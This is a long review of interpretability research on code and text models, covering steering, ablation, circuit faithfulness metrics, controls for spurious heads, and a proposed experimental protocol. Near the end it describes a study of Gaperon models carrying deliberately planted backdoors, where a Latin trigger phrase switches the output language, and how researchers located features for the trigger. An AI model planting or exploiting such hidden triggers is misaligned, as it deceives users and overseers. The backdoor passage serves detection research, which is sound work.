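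A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features and hope each represents a single recognisable property.

Tahimic and Cheng compared the features active at the end of the prompt in problems the model solved and problems it failed. They chose a feature in layer 16 that was active more often in the solved problems, by 22 percentage points. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream as the model ran. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. The model normally solves 29.9% of the problems, so steering on all of them would lower its solve rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

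To analyze attention, they added up the attention weights of all heads in the steered layer, from the last token of the prompt to each of the prompt's three parts. Steering with this feature raised the share of attention on the tests by 14.60 percentage points. Steering with a layer 25 feature that was more common in failed problems lowered that share by 12.69 points. The share on the description fell in both cases, by less than 8 points.

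These shifts are weak evidence for the conclusion about tests. The steering that increased attention to the tests broke more solutions than it fixed. The steering that reduced attention to them was ten times as strong and made the model repeat the token `8`. Steering a control feature at that strength also ruined the output, so the 12.69-point fall may be part of a general collapse. Tahimic and Cheng report no attention figures for the control feature, and their sums over all heads don't show whether any particular head attends to the tests.

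More importantly, the prompts never changed. A better experiment would change the expected value in one test but not the description, then make a similar change to the description but not the tests. If the solutions followed the tests more often than the description, one could patch heads to find which ones contribute to the difference.

Tahimic and Cheng also used weight orthogonalization, which edits a model's matrices so that they can't write along a chosen direction. Removing the direction of the layer 16 feature broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.0% for the control feature. After the edit, the model often wrote comments or nothing. This is good evidence that the model needs the direction to produce code, but it doesn't show that the direction represents correctness. Steering along it mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, which fits a role in formatting or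 in starting a program. The only control feature came from layer 1, so it may not be a fair comparison.

A similar problem affects their report that one feature detects incorrect programs with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines the share of flagged programs that are wrong with the share of wrong programs that are flagged. About 70% of the programs were wrong, so flagging every program would also score about 0.82.

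### Safe and vulnerable functions

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) had Gemma-2-2b classify 472 C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe (236 of each). They argue that the model relies on "safety detectors", heads that respond to safe coding patterns such as bounds checks, and that it classifies a function as vulnerable when these heads detect none.

They ranked heads by how concentrated their attention was, using only functions that the model classified correctly:

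$$I_h = (\bar m_{\text{vul}} - \bar m_{\text{safe}}) + 0.5\,(\bar H_{\text{safe}} - \bar H_{\text{vul}})$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy of its attention, which is higher when the head spreads its attention more widely. The top five heads all had negative scores, from −0.41 to −0.49, so their attention was more concentrated on safe functions. The top head was L5-H2 (layer 5, head 2).

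A difference in length could produce the same scores. A head that attends evenly to $n$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln n$. If the safe functions had 100 tokens and the vulnerable ones 400, such a head would score about −0.70, lower than any of the five, even though it attends evenly in both groups. Al Atiiq and colleagues balanced the number of functions in each group but don't mention matching them for length. They also found averages of 25,000 to 220,000 active units for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Such large counts are presumably totals over all the tokens in a function, in which case the vulnerable functions may well have been longer.

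Even if length played no part, concentrated attention doesn't show that a head is attending to a bounds check or that its output affects the answer. To test whether components matter, the researchers removed some of them. They replaced whole layers with their average activations and set selected neurons and heads to zero:

| Component removed | Vulnerable functions still classified correctly | Safe functions still classified correctly |
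|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head L0-H2 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The fall from 100% to 6% for layer 11 depends partly on how the functions were selected. The test included only functions that the model had already classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only go down. The percentages fit a sample of about 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions it classified correctly, the model had originally recognised only about 35% of the vulnerable functions and called most of the rest safe. Its few "vulnerable" answers may have been easy to overturn.

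The results also conflict with the idea that these heads are safety detectors. Removing a detector of safe patterns should make safe functions look vulnerable and leave the classification of vulnerable ones unchanged. Instead, performance fell more on vulnerable functions in every row of the table. Removing L0-H2, the only individual head in the table and the fifth-ranked by attention, lowered performance by 38.5 points on vulnerable functions and 4.9 on safe ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the model as having a "safety default" after ablation, but under their theory the default should be "vulnerable" when the safety signal is missing.

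The layer 11 result is also hard to interpret as damage to any one mechanism. If the damaged model still answered only "safe" or "vulnerable", it called 35% of the safe functions vulnerable but only 6% of the vulnerable ones. A whole layer does many things besides detecting vulnerabilities, and the study did not compare these removals with removing random layers, heads or neurons. The result for 20 neurons, fewer than 0.2% of those in the layer, is more specific. But the researchers chose those neurons because they were more active on vulnerable functions, and zeroing 20 other highly active neurons might also have caused damage.

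Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fool the model by adding an irrelevant bounds check to vulnerable code. This would also be a good test of their theory that L5-H2 is a safety detector. An experimenter could add either the irrelevant check or an unrelated statement of equal length to the same function. If they are right, the head should attend to the check and push the answer towards "safe", while the unrelated statement should have neither effect. Disabling the head should then remove most of the difference between the two answers.

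### Worked examples in the prompt

Prompts for vulnerability detection often include a few solved examples. In *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection*, Hannan (2026) selected examples that resembled the function being checked. This consistently improved results on Python and JavaScript but helped little on C and C++ datasets. Hannan then used a version of integrated gradients to score the prompt's tokens for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, 40% to 52% were in the examples and fewer than 2% were in the vulnerable code, even when the model answered correctly.

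The model may therefore be answering from the examples without finding the fault, but the percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, with 1,200 in the examples and 20 in the vulnerable code. If fifty tokens were picked at random, on average 60% would come from the examples and 1% from the vulnerable code, close to what Hannan found. Also, when a vulnerability consists of a missing check, tokens other than those marked as vulnerable may help reveal it.

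These scores describe parts of the prompt, so they don't identify the heads that read the examples. Swapping the labels on the examples would be a stronger test of whether the model uses the examples, since it keeps the prompt's length and almost all the code the same. If the answer changed, the experimenter could patch heads between the two prompts, as with `removed` and `retained`.

### Repairing outdated knowledge in the parameters

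One could edit the model's parameters so that it writes `pd.concat` without needing a comment about pandas in every prompt. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, tried this kind of edit with three code models, MiniCPM5-1B, OpenCoder-8B and OxCoder-9B, on 622 Python and 708 Rust tasks that require a changed library function. For each repair they had a description of the change and a correct solution, and they then tested the repaired model on the task without the description.

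Repair methods usually find the neurons most responsible for a failure and change them. To check whether these are the right neurons to change, Gu and colleagues scored each MLP neuron by its direct contribution to the logit difference between the correct token and its strongest rival. They summed the absolute contributions over all tokens that the model got wrong or only narrowly right. Then they calculated the smallest patch that would correct all of these tokens, allowing it to use every neuron in a layer, and listed the neurons that contributed most to it.

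The two lists overlapped by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap never exceeded 0.29 in 1,332 samples. Two unrelated lists would overlap by about 0.02, so attribution gives a little information about where a patch would go.

An invented example shows why the lists differ. Each neuron's output is its activation multiplied by a fixed write vector. Suppose neuron P has an activation of 2 and a write vector that has no effect on the choice between `pd` and `df`. Neuron Q has an activation of 0.1 and a write vector that favours `df` by 10 logits per unit of activation. Q contributes 1 logit to the error and P contributes nothing, so attribution ranks Q first. But shifting the choice towards `pd` by one logit requires a change of only 0.5 in P's write vector along the answer direction, compared with 10 in Q's.

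Highly attributed neurons can be good places for a repair. ASTRA, the researchers' own method, selects neurons by this attribution score, and the repaired models solved 66.7% of the tasks, compared with 20.1% without repair and 48.4% with STAR, the best competing method on average. Gu and colleagues also tried two gradient-based rankings with the same patching procedure. The direct attribution score gave the best result in five of six combinations of model and programming language, and was significantly better than both alternatives in three.

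A patch can succeed on many different sets of neurons, so a successful repair doesn't show that the chosen neurons caused the failure. In the invented example, changing P would fix the answer even though P had nothing to do with the error. Gu and colleagues also did not test randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of ASTRA's success depends on the ranking. Correcting the tokens one after another instead of all together lowered the success rate by 34.2 points.

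The study changes only MLP neurons, so it doesn't show which heads respond to a description of the new function. But when the researchers replaced the original task with a short specification that named the required function and its signature, the success rate of the unrepaired models fell from 17.4% to 13.6%. This is another case in which apparently useful information came with worse answers, although the wording of the whole prompt also changed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of naming the function.

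An experimenter could also test whether a repair imitates the effect of a comment by comparing the original model with the pandas comment to the repaired model without it. Both might write `pd`, but the original would have to get the information from the comment through attention, while the repaired model could produce it in a late MLP. ASTRA never selected a layer in the first 58% of any model's depth, as expected from a score that counts only direct contributions.

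### Attention patterns at scale

Patching every head on thousands of real programs would take a lot of compute. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, developed a way to select candidate heads with less compute. They treated each head's attention weights on a 256-token Java prompt as a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels. They trained an image model to fill in hidden parts of 72 million such images from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

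The trained image model turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, which the researchers used to group similar patterns for each head. Some groups had diagonal lines like those induction heads produce, others had vertical lines where a head attends strongly to one token, and others had repeated squares. The squares did not appear when the input was random tokens, so they may indicate that a head is processing real code.

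Katzy and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether the model's next token was correct, using only the group that each head's pattern belonged to. On samples where half of the model's predictions were correct, the classifier's accuracy was 55% to 70% depending on the task, and was highest for predicting the end of a line. Attention patterns therefore carry some information about errors, but for most tasks the classifier was not much better than chance.

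The researchers zeroed the heads that most influenced the classifier, testing the effect each time on 1,000 predictions that were originally correct and 1,000 that were originally wrong. On line endings, zeroing a small number of heads in the 15B model produced a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions, or 13.6% of the sample. The gain could differ in normal use, where the share of wrong predictions may not be 50%.

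The heads that the classifier relied on were also important to the code model. Removing enough of them, often a few hundred, made all the originally correct predictions wrong, while removing random heads caused a gradual decline. However, the classifier's scores did not show whether a head helped or hurt the code model. Removing a few heads whose patterns pointed to a correct answer improved the results, and so did removing a few whose patterns pointed to a wrong one. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete and that removing some heads settles the competition, but they have not tested this.

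To study comments, an experimenter could run the method on prompts with a relevant comment and with its control, then select the heads whose attention patterns move to a different group. That would miss heads that attend to the same place but take different information from it, like the one that closes strings in the sparse model of Gao and colleagues. The fixed prompt length of 256 tokens is another limitation, because a page of documentation would leave little room for code.

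### Context, heads and controls in the six studies

Only the first study in this table changes the meaning of part of the prompt while holding the length fixed, and only the last tests large numbers of heads against random ones:

| Study | Did the context vary? | Did the researchers alter heads? | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelsalam and colleagues | Yes, by one or two small changes | No, they patched the whole residual stream | Equal token counts, but no irrelevant edit |
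| Tahimic and Cheng | No, the prompts were the same with and without steering | No, they only measured attention | One control feature, but not for attention |
| Al Atiiq and colleagues | No, they compared different functions | Yes, with results for one head | No random removals |
| Hannan | The choice of examples varied, but the token scores cover one selection method | No | None given in the thesis's abstract |
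| Gu and colleagues | The description was present for the repair and absent in the test | No, they changed MLP neurons | Other rankings, but no random neurons |
| Katzy and colleagues | No, they used existing Java files | Yes, up to 800 at a time | Equal numbers of random heads |

None of these studies combines head scores with parameter scores on the same completions with and without repository context. Dai and colleagues measured how code from other files changes the answers, but didn't identify which components respond to it. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the features behind each line of generated code, but its method treats the outputs of the attention heads as fixed, so it can't attribute a change in the answer to a change in where a head attends.

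Such an experiment wouldn't require deleting whole files. Suppose an unfinished line calls a function that is imported from another file and takes its arguments in the order `(path, mode)`. Reversing the order in that file changes the correct first argument without shifting any tokens after the definition. The experimenter could patch heads between the two versions, then compare the parameter scores on the same pair. Reversing the arguments of a function that the line doesn't call would be the control.

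## How a claimed circuit is tested

A list of high-scoring heads is only a hypothesis about a circuit. To test it, an experimenter first lets only those heads respond to the comment, then lets only the other heads respond. The results depend heavily on the details of the test, and most of the evidence comes from text models.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Suppose the earlier experiments suggest that heads A, D and E carry the effect of the pandas comment. Let $m$ be the logit difference between `pd` and `df`, $C$ the proposed circuit, $N$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the model with every head held at its control value. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

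$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In the example, $m(N)$ is 1.5 and $m(\varnothing)$ is −1.2, which is the logit difference with the unrelated comment. Suppose the logit difference is 1.2 when A, D and E run normally and all other heads keep their control values. Faithfulness is then (1.2 + 1.2)/(1.5 + 1.2) = 0.89, so the three heads recover 89% of the effect of the comment's content.

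Completeness requires the reverse experiment. The experimenter holds A, D and E at their control values, lets everything else run normally, and measures how much of the effect survives:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{m(N \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A complete circuit would leave none of the effect. If the logit difference is −0.6, 22% of the effect (0.6/2.7) survives, so the circuit is incomplete. The 89% and the 22% add up to more than 100% because some of the effect can pass either through the three heads or around them.

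A stricter version of completeness removes the same heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and requires the two to stay close for every choice of $K$:

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

This test would show that a circuit is missing the backup head E. Removing A from the full model lowers its score only to 0.7 because E takes over, but removing A from a circuit of just A and D would lower its score to nearly zero.

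Minimality means that every head in the circuit matters, at least once some of the others are gone. For a head $v$, the test looks for the set $K$ of other heads that makes its removal matter most:

$$\max_{K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}} |m(C \setminus K) - m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$$

Removing E alone might lower the logit difference by only 0.3, but removing it after A has been removed might lower it by 1.0, so E belongs in the circuit. A head does not belong if removing it never changes the logit difference. All three criteria come from the 2022 study that traced the circuit for sentences about John and Mary.

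Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components such as head B, which work against the answer. It also depends on how many components the experimenter keeps. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure it at many circuit sizes and calculate two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the model's connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher, and therefore better, when the circuit includes components that promote the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, and zero is best. If faithfulness is 1.4 at half of the circuit sizes and 0.6 at the other half, CPR is 1.0, the same as for a circuit that matches the model at every size, but CMD is 0.4. CMD is the better score for explaining how a comment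 changes an answer, because the explanation should include the heads that counteract the change.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any faithfulness score:

- the size of the units, such as whole heads or their separate queries, keys and values
- whether to ablate the units or the connections between them
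- the replacement value
- the token positions
- the direction of patching
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

They then retested the circuit for the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small. Their score is the ratio $m(C)/m(N)$, which would be 80% instead of 89% in the pandas example. The original study had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at particular positions. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score, while ablating at every position lowered it. Resampling generally gave lower scores than mean ablation. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below zero to above 100%. The original circuit specifies both connections and positions, and the test closest to this description had a median score well above 100%.

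The order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, but calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives about 540%. In the real data, the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A circuit for comments could also work for one wording and fail for another, so results should include the spread as well as the average.

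Miller and colleagues also show that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer, so they knew the exact algorithm. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". In the compiled model, one connection gives the attention head no useful information except the tokens' positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves this information and the circuit doesn't need the connection. But zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection essential. Three automated search methods, which used resampling, recovered the circuit perfectly when it was also defined by resampling. They had seemed to miss part of it earlier because the researchers had defined it by zero ablation.

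### A circuit for learning from labelled examples

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied the three criteria to a behaviour that depends entirely on context. Their prompts list up to 12 sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as `foo` or `bar`, and end with an unlabelled sentence. The model has to work out from the examples that `foo` marks compliments, say, and `bar` marks complaints. The study covered three text models with three to four billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, the proposed circuit works as follows:

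1. About 20 heads in the middle layers record the class of each sentence at the label that follows it.
2. Two heads work out the class of the new sentence at the end of the prompt.
3. About 90 "reader" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the labels with a matching class and copy them. Later heads and MLPs turn the result into logits.
4. A "gate" signal indicates whether any label has appeared more than once. If so, it shifts the readers' attention from the first token of the prompt to the labels.
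5. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label.

To test faithfulness, the researchers kept the named heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the last position. The earlier positions ran normally, so this tests how the model reads the labels, not how it records the classes. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one. For `foo` and `bar`, the full model's score was 0.55, and the tests gave these results:

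| Source of the replacement values | Heads kept | Score with the circuit | Score with random heads | Score with no heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary text | 67 | −0.88 | −0.79 | −0.81 |
| Another prompt with the same labels | 79 | 0.27 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Another prompt with the same labels | 189 | 1.44 | −0.09 | not given |

Replacing head outputs with their averages over ordinary text made the test useless, because the circuit did no better than random heads or no heads at all. Those averages, like zeros, are too far from the heads' normal outputs for the late layers to handle. With replacement values from a matching prompt, the test clearly distinguished the circuit from random heads.

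Faithfulness, by the formula from Mueller and colleagues, was about 0.6 for the circuit with 79 heads and 2.3 for the one with 189. The larger circuit scores higher than the full model because the heads outside it mostly lower the correct label's score. Gao and Gao consider it complete in the layers that read the labels, because removing the remaining heads there does no harm. But its score is more than twice the model's, so it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, and CMD would penalise it.

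They also report that they first made the easy mistake of taking each replacement value from the next prompt in the dataset. That prompt had the same sentences and pattern of labels but different label words, so the replacement contained information about the right answer, and the 79-head circuit scored 0.49 above the full model instead of 0.28 below it. A control comment for the pandas example could cause the same error if it came from another file that warns about removed functions.

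The reverse experiment gave a clearer result. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, removing the 189 heads lowered the score by 0.61, and removing every head lowered it by 0.60. Minimality was harder to establish. Removing any single head lowered the score by at most 0.14. Removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers barely changed it. Removing the 24 brakes raised the score by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

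Gao and Gao attribute this to the size of each head's output. No head added more than 0.2 to the score directly, so a score of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. The minimality criterion requires individual heads to become necessary once others are gone, but Gao and Gao did not test for this.

### Controls for a claim about context

Random heads are a fair baseline only if they match the circuit in number and come from the same layers. Late heads affect the logits more directly than early ones, so a circuit of late heads would easily beat random heads drawn from the whole model. Comparing the circuit with larger random sets is an even stricter test. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports circuits that were 80% more faithful than random circuits containing up to 60% of the model. The tasks included the Python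 docstring task.

The circuit should also stay inactive when the added text is irrelevant. If the experimenter replaces one unrelated comment with another, copying the outputs of A, D and E between the two runs should hardly change the logit difference. In a control of this kind, Gao and Gao found that replacing one example sentence with another of the same class and length changed the score by 0.08, compared with −2.87 for a sentence of the other class.

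A claimed circuit must be tested on new prompts because any search partly fits the prompts it uses. Gao and Gao confirmed their sets of heads on new prompts, but drew them from the same pools of sentences as the search prompts. Mueller and colleagues' private test set is stricter because its names and objects do not appear in the data available for the search. For code, the experimenter should hold out whole repositories rather than single files, because files in one repository often share helper functions, variable names and copied lines.

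Renaming identifiers tests whether the circuit depends on particular words. If the experimenter renames `df` to `tbl` throughout the prompt, the same heads should now favour `pd` over `tbl`. If they don't, they may respond to the familiar token `df` rather than to a variable that holds a table. A renamed prompt is useful only if it has the same number of tokens and the full model still answers it correctly.

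Ranking many heads on few prompts also produces false positives. CodeLlama-7B has 1,024 heads, so testing each at the usual 5% level would flag about 51 even if none mattered. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.005%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the selected heads.

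The highest scores are also inflated by chance. Suppose a useless head's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. Its average over 25 prompts then has a standard error of 0.1, and the highest average among 1,024 such heads would be about 0.32, slightly more than the 0.3 that head E adds. Measuring the selected heads again on new prompts removes this inflation.

Gao and Gao counted a head as a brake if removing it raised the score and the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero. They report no correction for the number of heads tested. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 13 of the 288 heads tested met this criterion, and about seven would be expected to meet it by chance.

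*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes another safeguard. One participating team redrew the set of prompts many times and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign. This removes connections with unstable scores, but it would also remove those that help on some kinds of prompt and hurt on others.

Ablating the circuit should remove the comment's effect without damaging the model's other abilities. The experimenter can test the ablated model on prompts with no comment, prompts with comments about other libraries, and a general benchmark such as HumanEval. Gao and Gao report no such check, so some of their 189 heads may be necessary for tasks unrelated to labels.

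### Models with a known circuit

An experimenter who knows the true circuit can check directly whether a search method finds it. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to solve the task about John and Mary with a circuit they specified in advance. They scored each search method by AUROC, the probability that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random connection from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

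Their benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), also includes four ordinary language models with unknown circuits, where CPR and CMD take the place of AUROC. The tasks are the sentences about names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. None of them involves code. The table combines some of their results with later ones from Arad and colleagues:

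| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, names, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, colours, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Actual patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Simple gradient estimate | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
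| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, whole heads and MLPs | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Average of four methods (2025) | not given | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Removal of unstable connections (2025) | not given | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Actual patching scores each connection exactly, yet it did worse than a random ranking on the planted circuit, although it was among the best methods for GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it was so slow that they used fewer examples, and because measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

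Ranking whole heads and MLPs also did much worse than ranking connections. Including a head brings in all its outgoing connections, so circuits of whole heads can't be as small as circuits of individual connections. Most studies of code models rank whole heads, so the circuits they report may be larger than the actual mechanism.

The later methods brought modest gains on some tasks and a loss on at least one. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B, removing unstable connections gave a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from the simple gradient estimate. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of the gradient methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that MAttr, the Matryoshka method of Arora and colleagues, gets most of its CPR lead on the benchmark from circuits with faithfulness above 1. The method with the highest CPR therefore doesn't necessarily find the circuits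 that behave most like the model.

### The same heads in another training run

A circuit found in one model may not exist in another with the same design and training data. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style text models repeatedly from different random starting points. They used 50 runs for each design with two, four or eight layers and five for each with 12 layers. For a head $h$ in one run, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other run:

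$$S_h = \frac{1}{R-1} \sum_{n \ne m} \max_{j} \; \bar{s}(h, j)$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs, $m$ is the run that contains $h$, and $j$ covers the heads in the same layer of run $n$. The similarity $\bar{s}$ is the cosine similarity between the two heads' attention weights, averaged over a set of prompts.

The middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The drop was larger in deeper models, and stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than the stable ones. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that limits parameter growth, made heads considerably more stable.

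These scores compare only attention, so two heads that both attend to the first token would score close to 1 even if their outputs were completely different. A low score doesn't prove that the mechanism is different either, because another training run could divide the same computation differently among its heads. The models were also much smaller than current code models. Still, a finding about a particular head in CodeLlama-7B is about one set of trained parameters, and a retrained CodeLlama might not have an equivalent head in the same place.

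Gao and Gao found that the five strongest readers have the same layer and head numbers in the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which both have 36 layers. The same is true of the five strongest brakes. The researchers could not tell whether this match came from initialisation, the order of the training data or the task. The same roles appeared in all three model families, but in different heads.

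In small models trained from scratch, whether the gate appeared depended on the training data. It was absent in all six runs where copying a label was always correct. When the labels gave no information about the answer unless one was repeated, the gate appeared in all four runs that learned the task. A code model's response to comments may likewise depend on how reliable the comments in its training data were.

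### Several circuits that pass the same test

More than one circuit in a model can also pass the same test. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that handles the sentences about John and Mary, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test sentence.

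The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those that appear in either one. This is about twice the overlap expected by chance, since two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Removing either circuit while leaving everything else in place lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing. Both circuits therefore also passed a completeness test, even though most of the other circuit was still in place when the model failed.

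As Chen and colleagues found more such circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three connections, none of them essential, because for each one they could find another good circuit that lacked it. Backup heads don't explain this, since each circuit works by itself.

These results may partly reflect how easy the test was. The main experiments used zero ablation, which puts the model in an unusual state, and the search was trained to find connections that work in that state. The model may not use all of them in normal operation. The accuracy measure also requires only that the right name score higher, by any margin. Requiring each circuit to reproduce the full model's logit difference on individual prompts, with resampling instead of zero ablation, might eliminate many alternative circuits.

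Even so, a circuit that passes these tests is sufficient but may not be the only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) observes that the circuit a method finds depends on the threshold, the measure, the direction of patching and the data, yet researchers usually report it as a single fixed circuit. It also notes that edge pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep, works on models as large as CodeLlama-13B. Larger code models have more possible circuits, so researchers using such methods on them should repeat the search instead of reporting the first result.

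### A protocol for the pandas comment

An experimenter could test a proposed circuit for the pandas comment in this order:

1. Before looking at any heads, choose the measure, the ablation and the thresholds. A good choice is the logit difference between `pd` and `df`, with replacement values from several unrelated comments of equal length.
2. Collect prompts from many repositories, and reserve some whole repositories for the final test.
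3. On the remaining repositories, estimate every head's effect from gradients. Patch the best candidates in both directions, singly and in groups, and correct for the number of heads tested.
4. Fix the circuit, then measure its faithfulness, completeness and minimality on the reserved repositories. Report the spread across prompts as well as the averages.
5. Compare it with several hundred random sets of heads, matched by layer and number.
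6. Repeat the test with a new unrelated comment, with `retained` in place of `removed`, with `df` renamed, and with `import pandas as pan`.
7. Ablate the circuit and check completions without the comment, as well as the score on HumanEval.
8. Repeat the search with other prompts, with mean ablation, and with a penalty for reusing the same heads. If a different set of heads also passes, report both sets.

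## What a change in attribution shows about the mechanism

Head A in the pandas example adds 0.1 to the logit difference between `pd` and `df` with the unrelated comment and 1.6 with the relevant one. It is tempting to conclude that the model writes `pd` because A reads the comment and acts on it. That conclusion depends on several claims:

1. A's score changed when the context changed.
2. The change came from the comment's meaning.
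3. A causes the changed answer.
4. We know A's role, which is to read that a function no longer exists and promote the replacement.
5. The model therefore answers by this mechanism.

Good controls and fresh prompts can establish that A's score changed. Each of the other claims needs its own evidence. All the experiments below used text models.

### Meaning and wording

A head may respond to how a comment is phrased, or to a pattern that the comment happens to complete. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) gave text models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". They kept only prompts where the model gave either the copied or the recalled answer, and GPT-2 small copied the false one in 95% of these cases.

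Replacing the opening word "Redefine" with "Fact Check" lowered GPT-2's share of true answers from 5.0% to 3.4%, and "Review" lowered it to 1.9%. If GPT-2 were using the meaning of the opening word, "Fact Check" should have raised the share. Turning the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") raised it to 49.8%, although the false claim was still in the prompt. The question prompts came from a somewhat different set, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain. But much of the false claim's influence seems to come from GPT-2 completing a repeated sentence, and a head that promotes "Google" may only be contributing to that repetition. The question format had a smaller effect on the two larger models in the study.

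An experimenter can test whether A responds to the comment's wording or its meaning. If A's score rises with several paraphrases of the pandas comment but stays low when `retained` replaces `removed`, wording is an unlikely explanation. Abdelsalam and colleagues changed single words in comments and found that meaning can affect a code model's answer. Even so, A might respond to something narrower than the whole statement, such as a negative word near a function name. A comment saying that pandas 2 removed some other function would test this.

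### Responding and controlling

A component can respond reliably to a piece of text yet have almost no influence on the answer. The clearest evidence concerns sparse autoencoder features rather than attention heads. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors deliberately added by their developers. A three-word Latin phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and a different phrase makes it continue in German.

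The researchers looked for features that are active on the last token of the phrase but not on ordinary translation requests or general training text. They then tested whether these features control the switch. In one test they removed the features while the phrase was present, and in the other they added a feature's direction to prompts without the phrase. These are results from layer 15 of the model with eight billion parameters:

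| Features | Detection of the phrase (F1) | Switches after adding a feature, without the phrase | Switches with the phrase, before and after removing the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 1% | No fall |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 82%, 3% |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92%, 0% |

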